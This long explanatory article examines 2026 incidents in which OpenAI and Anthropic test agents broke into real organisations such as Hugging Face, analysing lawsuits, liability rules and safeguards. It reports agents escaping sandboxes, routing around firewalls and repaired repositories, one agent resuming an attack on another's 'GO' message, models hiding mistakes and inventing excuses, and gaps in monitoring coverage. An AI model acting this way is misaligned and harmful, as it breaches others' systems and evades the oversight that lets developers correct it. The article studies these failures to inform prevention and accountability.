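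Prosecutors don't always have to prove that a defendant actually knew a fact. American courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. A courier who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs can't escape conviction by refusing to look inside. The staff on call at OpenAI looked into the alert of 27 June and advised that the run could continue, which seems more like bad judgement than deliberate avoidance. A criminal investigation could obtain internal messages, which might show otherwise.

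The federal government has shown little interest in such a case. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called autonomous attacks "the new frontier". He said the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes, but should not punish people whose lawfully created models were altered by a criminal. The attack on Hugging Face fits neither category, because OpenAI did not build its model for crime and no criminal altered it.

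Patel was describing priorities, not interpreting the law. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department will investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. The usual time limit for federal charges is five years, so a later administration could take a different view of the 2026 attacks.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California brought a civil case, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state has to show that its claims are more likely true than not.

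One claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state mainly alleges under this law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while breaking its internal policies. This claim depends on what people at OpenAI said and did, so the agents' states of mind hardly matter.

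The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples are a blocked highway and a factory that pollutes the air. Here the community is everyone with a computer connected to the internet. California argues that the danger to these people outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

The word "unsafe" matters because it changes what the court has to weigh. OpenAI ran its hacking tests to learn how dangerous its models were, and the public benefits from that knowledge, so OpenAI would have a strong case if the court weighed testing against no testing. California wants the court to weigh careless testing against careful testing. Then the only benefits that would count in OpenAI's favor are those it gained by leaving out the precautions, such as speed or lower costs.

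A nuisance claim suits a continuing condition better than a single accident, and OpenAI could argue that it has since fixed the problem. California says the attack was one of many incidents and that the company has not disclosed them all. American courts also disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. A California appeals court accepted a public nuisance claim against former makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Neither case involved harm done by software during a test.

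### From "do not behave predictably" to "entirely foreseeable"

The state says both that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These claims appear to conflict. If nobody can predict what the agents will do, it seems odd to blame OpenAI for not expecting the attack.

The contradiction disappears if "predictable" refers to a particular act and "foreseeable" to a kind of harm. The California Attorney General says OpenAI knew that its models often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks. In the Los Angeles Times, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, draws a comparison with an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked, though he was not sure he would go as far as calling the models tigers without locks.

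This reasoning reverses Matthias's argument. He was right that a developer can't control each decision of a machine that learns. But the developer controls whether to run the machine, what access to give it and what barriers to put around it, and should take more care over these choices the less predictable the machine's decisions are. If courts accept this, much of the responsibility gap closes for developers who know that their systems are unpredictable, though it remains for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

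"Entirely" is still an exaggeration, since OpenAI had less reason to expect an attack by hundreds of agents than to expect some kind of intrusion. But the state may need to prove only that some kind of intrusion was foreseeable. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not its exact extent or how it came about.

OpenAI's public reply does not address this argument. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem since July. He adds that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

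The complaint of unfairness has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into real companies, and Meta and Google have disclosed similar cases. But pointing to what others do is a limited defence. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm that a radio would have warned it about. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose, but the court held the company liable because a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution. Pusateri's point may even help the state, because if every laboratory knew that agents could behave like this, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

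### What the state could win

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair practices and give up any resulting profits.

Civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, or $5,000 for the two named companies together. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

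| What counts as one violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The attack as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each recorded action of the attackers | 17,600 | $88 million |

These totals are illustrations, not figures from the complaint. Misleading statements to the public could add many more violations. A penalty of $400,000 would hardly deter a large company. A court-enforced order requiring OpenAI to change its testing could affect its conduct much more than the fines.

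The suit has already yielded some useful information. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public, although it admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. The complaint also says that repairing the damage occupied Hugging Face's whole security team for two weeks. If the case survives the early motions, OpenAI will have to answer the state's questions under a court's supervision.

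### Arizona's criminal investigation

Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies. Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) quotes her referring to the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Her office is examining whether someone is continuing to break Arizona law.

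Mayes did not name the other companies or the banks, and she announced no charges. According to Infobae, nothing published so far explains what the agents did inside the banks or whether any customers lost money. It also reports that a series of outages at American institutions, including some banks, had fed fears of attacks by agents, although nobody had disclosed one. For now, the investigation is weak evidence that agents have broken into banks, though it more strongly suggests that a state prosecutor thinks criminal law might apply.

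If Mayes brings charges, she will face much the same difficulty as a federal prosecutor, because state hacking laws also generally require a person to act knowingly or intentionally. Her separate suit of 14 October against OpenAI avoids this difficulty. It concerns the design of ChatGPT and relies on Arizona's consumer fraud law.

Other states have mostly asked for information or a halt. In August, Iowa Attorney General (2026) led a coalition of 15 states that told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could run them responsibly. Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August. Florida went further in September and asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports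 that the judge has not yet ruled on this request.

### "The AI did it"

OpenAI has described the attack as dangerous actions "that no human directed". That appears to be true, but it is no longer a defence to a civil claim in California. Since January 2026, a state law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm.

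Suppose the small manufacturer whose server failed sues both the user who wanted last year's prices and the agent's developer. Without AB 316, the developer could argue that the agent's own decision caused the loss, rather than anything the developer did. Courts sometimes accept this argument when the decision was a person's. For example, a shop that sells a kitchen knife usually isn't liable for a stabbing, because the customer freely chose to commit it. AB 316 prevents developers from making the same argument about an agent's decision.

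AB 316 rules out one answer to the question of who is responsible, but it does not make anyone liable, which is left to the court. The manufacturer still has to show that the developer or the user did something wrong and that this caused the loss. The developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the intrusion, or that the user was more at fault for giving the agent too much access.

A group of nonprofits is now relying on such a rule. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to ban the companies from developing any system more capable than their current best. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint cites a California law against blaming harm on an AI's autonomy, a description that matches AB 316.

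The advocacy groups' legal grounds resemble the state's, but their position is weaker. Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. Even if a judge accepts that as a loss, banning progress at five companies is a very large remedy for it. A court that finds the companies' testing careless could order better testing instead.

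### Negligence or strict liability

Hugging Face could have sued for its losses, but Delangue said on 31 July that it would not do so for now. If another victim sues, it will probably have to prove negligence. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims claim damages, but only for conduct that breaks the Act, so a claim under it raises the same problem of intention. The Act also expressly excludes claims about the negligent design of software.

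A developer sued under a negligence rule pays for harm its agent causes only if the developer failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Straits Times that some people favour strict liability for companies whose agents break out, while others would ask whether the company was careless or the accident unavoidable.

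An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a developer's tests carry a 10% chance each year of a break-in that would cost outsiders $20 million. A better sandbox costs $1 million a year and reduces the chance to 2%. It prevents an expected loss of

(0.10 − 0.02) × $20 million = $1.6 million a year

so the developer ought to build it. Either rule should persuade the developer to do so, provided that victims always recover their losses. With the sandbox in place, an expected loss of 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000 a year remains. Under negligence the victims bear this loss, because the developer has been careful. Under strict liability the developer bears it.

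The liability rule affects how many tests the developer runs. If the tests are worth $300,000 a year to the company after it has paid for the sandbox, but outsiders' expected loss is larger than that, the company will run them under a negligence rule. Under strict liability it will cancel them, because it would have to pay for those losses. Cancelling them is good if they benefit only the company, but may be bad if they reveal dangers that everyone needs to know about. This is the best argument against strict liability for safety testing.

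Both rules work badly when victims don't recover damages. If only half of them find out who harmed them, sue and win, the sandbox saves the developer $800,000 instead of $1.6 million, and going without it is cheaper. This is a real concern because the two victims that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Strict liability helps somewhat, because victims don't have to use the developer's records to work out which precaution was missing. It doesn't help victims who never learn of the attack, so a duty to report incidents may matter as much for deterrence as the choice between the two rules.

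Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares the agent to an employee. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a member of its staff had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an agent's break-in very differently. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Extending this rule to agents would be narrower than full strict liability, because the company would pay only when the agent did something that would be wrongful if a person did it.

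Such a rule would need a way to decide when software has acted wrongfully. Chiappetta and Mahari's scale for scoring purposeful behaviour could help, as could the proposal in *Operational Agency* to let goal-directedness stand in for a guilty mind. Both are easier to accept in a civil case, where the developer pays damages, than in a criminal one.

Strict liability could cover users too. They can't inspect the model, but they decide which passwords to give it and whether to watch it work. Users would have little reason to be careful with access if only developers paid, and developers could sell riskier agents if only their customers faced the lawsuits. Making both liable to the victim avoids these problems, but developers write the contracts and would probably pass much of the cost on to users. Small businesses might then stop using agents altogether, even for harmless work.

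Liability does not deter a company any further once the potential loss exceeds what it can pay. A company worth $100 billion has no more to lose from a harm of $10 trillion than from one of $100 billion. Athrappully reports that, according to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission in November that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Weil suggested in a 2024 article that courts could address this problem by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that might easily have become uninsurable disasters. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, since the agents held credentials with which they could have done much more damage. Setting the award would be difficult because a court would have to put a dollar value on a disaster that did not happen.

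### What no court has decided

Boston 25 News reports that Congress has stopped short of regulating AI, which may change now that Democrats have won control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that he opposes the liability exemption he says AI companies are asking for. Without a federal law, courts, mostly state ones, will answer these questions case by case.

No court has ruled on whether an agent's intrusion can count as its developer's own intentional access, and the Justice Department has not asked one to. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, either. It is unclear how much AB 316 will help California in its own case, because the law refers to harm to "the plaintiff", and the state is suing on behalf of the public, not for damage to its own computers.

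A Florida judge may be the first to consider strict liability for AI. PPC Land's *florida sues openai and sam altman over chatgpt public safety risks* (2026) lists it among the claims in a suit the state filed in June. But that case is about what ChatGPT told its users, so a ruling might not extend to an agent that acts on a stranger's computer.

The next company will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an incident. Calo told The Straits Times that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but later defendants could not. He said that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

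## How far can such acts be prevented?

A company that can foresee a break-in by its agents still has to decide where to stop it. Routine activity theory, a theory in criminology that Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979, helps here because it doesn't depend on the offender's motives. In this theory, a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. For example, a thief walking past a station steals a bicycle because it has no lock and nobody is watching. Changing any one of these conditions would have prevented the theft.

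### Who could have stopped the incidents of 2026

Later versions of the theory add people who control the offender or the setting. A *handler* has influence over the offender, as a parent has over a teenager, and a *place manager* runs the setting, as a landlord does. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply these roles to AI agents. The developer is the handler, the host of the environment is the place manager, and the owner of the target is the guardian. One organisation can hold several roles. OpenAI was both handler and place manager for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it trained them and ran their sandboxes.

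| Position | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No monitor read the agents' reasoning | Product filters were off | Product filters were off on purpose |
| Host | A shared repository could reach the internet | A testing partner left the internet open, and PyPI accepted a disposable email address | AISI allowed internet access and had no live monitoring |
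| Owner of the target | Monitoring picked up the attack but did not alert the staff on call | Two victims noticed nothing | A maintainer refused the malicious code |

A guardian has to be capable as well as present. Hugging Face's software combined the early signs of the intrusion into a clear signal, but gave the alert too low a priority to wake anybody. The targets were also unusually suitable, because a leaked password is valuable, easy to find and usable from anywhere, and hundreds of agents can take it at once.

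The theory fits less well in one respect, because a parent's influence over a teenager depends on affection or shame, which a developer can't use on an agent. However, a developer can read an agent's working notes, stop it mid-task and retrain it, which no parent can do with a teenager. Cohen and Felson also took the supply of offenders as given, whereas AI developers create the agents that might offend. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore give developers the main responsibility for prevention in most cases. They add that a victim who could easily have blocked an attack did not necessarily have a duty to do so.

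### What the safeguards achieved

The largest reported effect comes from preliminary experiments described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Break-ins by OpenAI's agents fell roughly a hundredfold when the company replaced the short, generic instructions it uses to test research models with the instructions and software of its products. The report names ChatGPT's software in one passage and Codex's in another. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

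Telling an agent that a target is off limits takes much less effort, and it worked well on one model. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was long established made almost no difference (67%), since the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's own system forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading, while a firm note from the operator cut the figure to zero.

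Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When there were clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more readily but did not change its behavior much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Reminders also lose their effect as a run goes on. Even so, a sentence about scope is an easy precaution, and none of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents included one.

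Anthropic also rebuilt the situations in simulation to see whether its newer models behave better. It ran one scenario, a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, 150 times. In another, it gave the models ordinary programming tasks that they couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of a sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
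|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 was an exception, and the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of just over 20%. Anthropic warns against ranking the models closely by this test, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 may be no worse than those older models, but the figures don't show that they are better. The programming tasks give much stronger evidence of improvement.

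The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often real work creates similar conditions.

A third scenario copied a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did in 38% of runs. This suggests that developers can prevent some attacks by removing from training the tasks that reward cheating. Mythos 5 scored 0% here but 82% in the hacking exercise, so good behavior in one test can be weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

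Nearly all these figures come from developers testing their own products on failures they had already studied, so the size of each effect is less certain than its direction.

### Simple barriers

A routine check stopped the worst attack in AISI's tests. Changes to a software project need approval, and the maintainer refused it. The maintainer didn't need to know whether the contributor was a person or a machine, or what the contributor wanted. The member of the public who opened a suspicious file in isolation was also following ordinary good practice. Both barriers depended on people being careful, and AISI points out that no technical barrier in place would reliably stop a more capable agent.

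Another simple barrier is to give the model a way to abandon a task. A working stop command might well have prevented the intrusion by the early version of Opus 4.6. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. However, a model may also learn to call hard tasks impossible. Anthropic searched the training of Mythos 5 for cases in which the model argued its way around a constraint, and in 18.6% of those cases it had made up an excuse to give up.

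### Blocked routes lead to new ones

Criminologists call it *displacement* when crime moves because somebody has blocked it. Mythos 5 did something similar when it switched email providers, and so did the agent that used a different server to get round an Australian agency's firewall.

The clearest example is OpenAI's own repair, a rebuilt software repository that the company brought online at 01:16 on 6 July. Three attempts to reach the internet through it failed that afternoon. Another succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, and agents had a new message board by that afternoon.

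Displacement doesn't make barriers useless. Every detour takes time and gives somebody another chance to notice, and some agents give up. But large numbers of agents wear barriers down. Suppose a set of defences stops 999 attempts in 1,000. If 700 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

and that agent can then tell the others how it did so. OpenAI's answer is to use several controls that don't depend on one another, so that one flaw is not enough, and to have its own AI models keep testing them.

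An agent that has held back can also resume when another agent tells it to. One agent at OpenAI paused because Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI says it is building training tasks that teach models to distrust such instructions.

### What monitoring missed

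OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Before July it had used such monitors mainly on its staff's coding agents and many of its training runs, but not on the tests that led to the attack. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack and improving its monitoring to find the same kinds of behaviour, so the monitors may do less well against something new.

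In the training runs behind two other cases, OpenAI's monitors ran but covered only 20% of samples, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. At that coverage, even a monitor that caught every fault in the samples it checked would have an 80% chance of missing a fault that occurred only once. If the fault occurred in 20 separate samples, the chance of missing it every time would be about 1% (0.8²⁰). Partial monitoring can therefore work for common faults but protects poorly against a rare disaster. In one of the two cases, it took six weeks to discover that a model had been leaving itself instructions to conceal mistakes.

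Anthropic checked which of its own safeguards would have caught its first three incidents:

- The filters against hacking in its products would have ended all three runs almost at once. But they would also end any legitimate hacking test.
- A program that reviews each action before the agent takes it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. After a denial, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, whereas Mythos 5 often tried something similar and met another denial.
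- A monitor that reads records afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When it saw the actions without the model's reasoning, it flagged about half.
- New monitors built to block escapes from a sandbox reliably caught the behaviour.

The third result supports a recommendation by Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. He says overseers should rely on records the agent can't alter, not on its own account of what it did. A model's visible reasoning is still useful, but penalising the model for bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning while the behaviour continues.

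Closer human monitoring can't fill all these gaps. Everett Lupton, a lawyer quoted in the same article, points out that nobody can follow every action of an agent that makes many decisions quickly. He recommends limiting its access, requiring approval for sensitive actions and stopping it automatically when something unusual happens. An alarm must also lead to a response, as OpenAI's alert of 27 June showed.

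### When a person wants the crime

These safeguards are designed for users who want the agent to behave. When someone uses AI to commit a crime, the developer has to control a customer who is trying to mislead them.

Developers can ban accounts used for crime. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation described in its September 2026 report, used the cases to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. A ban interrupts a crime and may expose the methods behind it, but the offender can open another account or use a stolen key. If the key was stolen, closing the account also cuts off the victim's access.

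Limits on access can stop an offender before he does any damage. A developer can refuse dangerous requests from the public and reserve some abilities for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic believes the filters on its recent models would make attacks like those in its incidents very difficult. Such filters also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack.

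Banks and other targets can block outside AI agents. A bank that lets only people log in protects its customers from a thief's agent and from mistakes by their own agents. But the bank may struggle to tell an agent from a person using the same browser, and a block shuts out customers who rely on an agent to pay their bills. Blocking agents also doesn't help someone who is tricked by a fake investment scheme into transferring the money himself. Delaying large payments to new recipients would help in that case, whether or not the fraudster used AI.

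A developer loses all its controls over a model once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without an account, and the developer can't make people delete it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, open models will match the hacking skills of July's best models between November 2026 and February 2027. Restricting a closed model may therefore give defenders only months of extra time. Success on a test doesn't guarantee a working criminal operation, and running hundreds of agents for days is expensive. Still, OpenAI calls deliberate attacks by groups of agents a credible near-term threat. Open models can also help defenders, as one did in Hugging Face's investigation.

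Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer control how it is used, and prevention falls to those who host the model and those it might be used to attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued for this kind of resilience. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that they compare AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safe enough for wide use. The comparison is reasonable for dangers that nobody can withdraw from circulation, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the safeguards. AISI's advice to get basic security right and check outside code carefully is sensible, but some of the people who have to follow it are unpaid volunteers who maintain free software.

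### What developers changed, paused and shelved

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI now bars high-risk work from direct or indirect internet access, apart from a store of saved web material for specific tasks. It requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule addresses what went wrong in June. Some other measures were still unfinished in August, including a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

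Anthropic has tightened its monitoring and set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without the usual filters. AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access. It is also introducing live monitoring, along with checks that each task can be solved by permitted means.

The most expensive decision may have been to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in how it reported its work to users. This is good evidence that a developer's tests can stop a release. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders can't tell how close other models came to failing.

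*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly ordinary when it isn't. Ordinary measures, such as a closed network and a prompt response to alarms, would probably have prevented the attack of July 2026, so OpenAI has a good answer in that case. The objection is stronger for future models, which may find flaws in the network faster than people can repair them. Anthropic says secure infrastructure can be only one layer of defence and that its models should behave well when other layers fail.

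### What outsiders may inspect

Outside evaluators can check such claims only if they have access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the weeks when staff missed the warnings, which matter more for prevention.

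METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader because it covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The investigation runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to any extension. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident. Because these investigations take place after the incidents, they can improve later safeguards but can't stop a test that is going wrong.

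The law gives outsiders less than these agreements do. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents they studied would fall outside the law's narrow definition of such an incident, though they leave the question to legal specialists. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. If both readings are right, these rules might not require a developer to report another such incident during testing.
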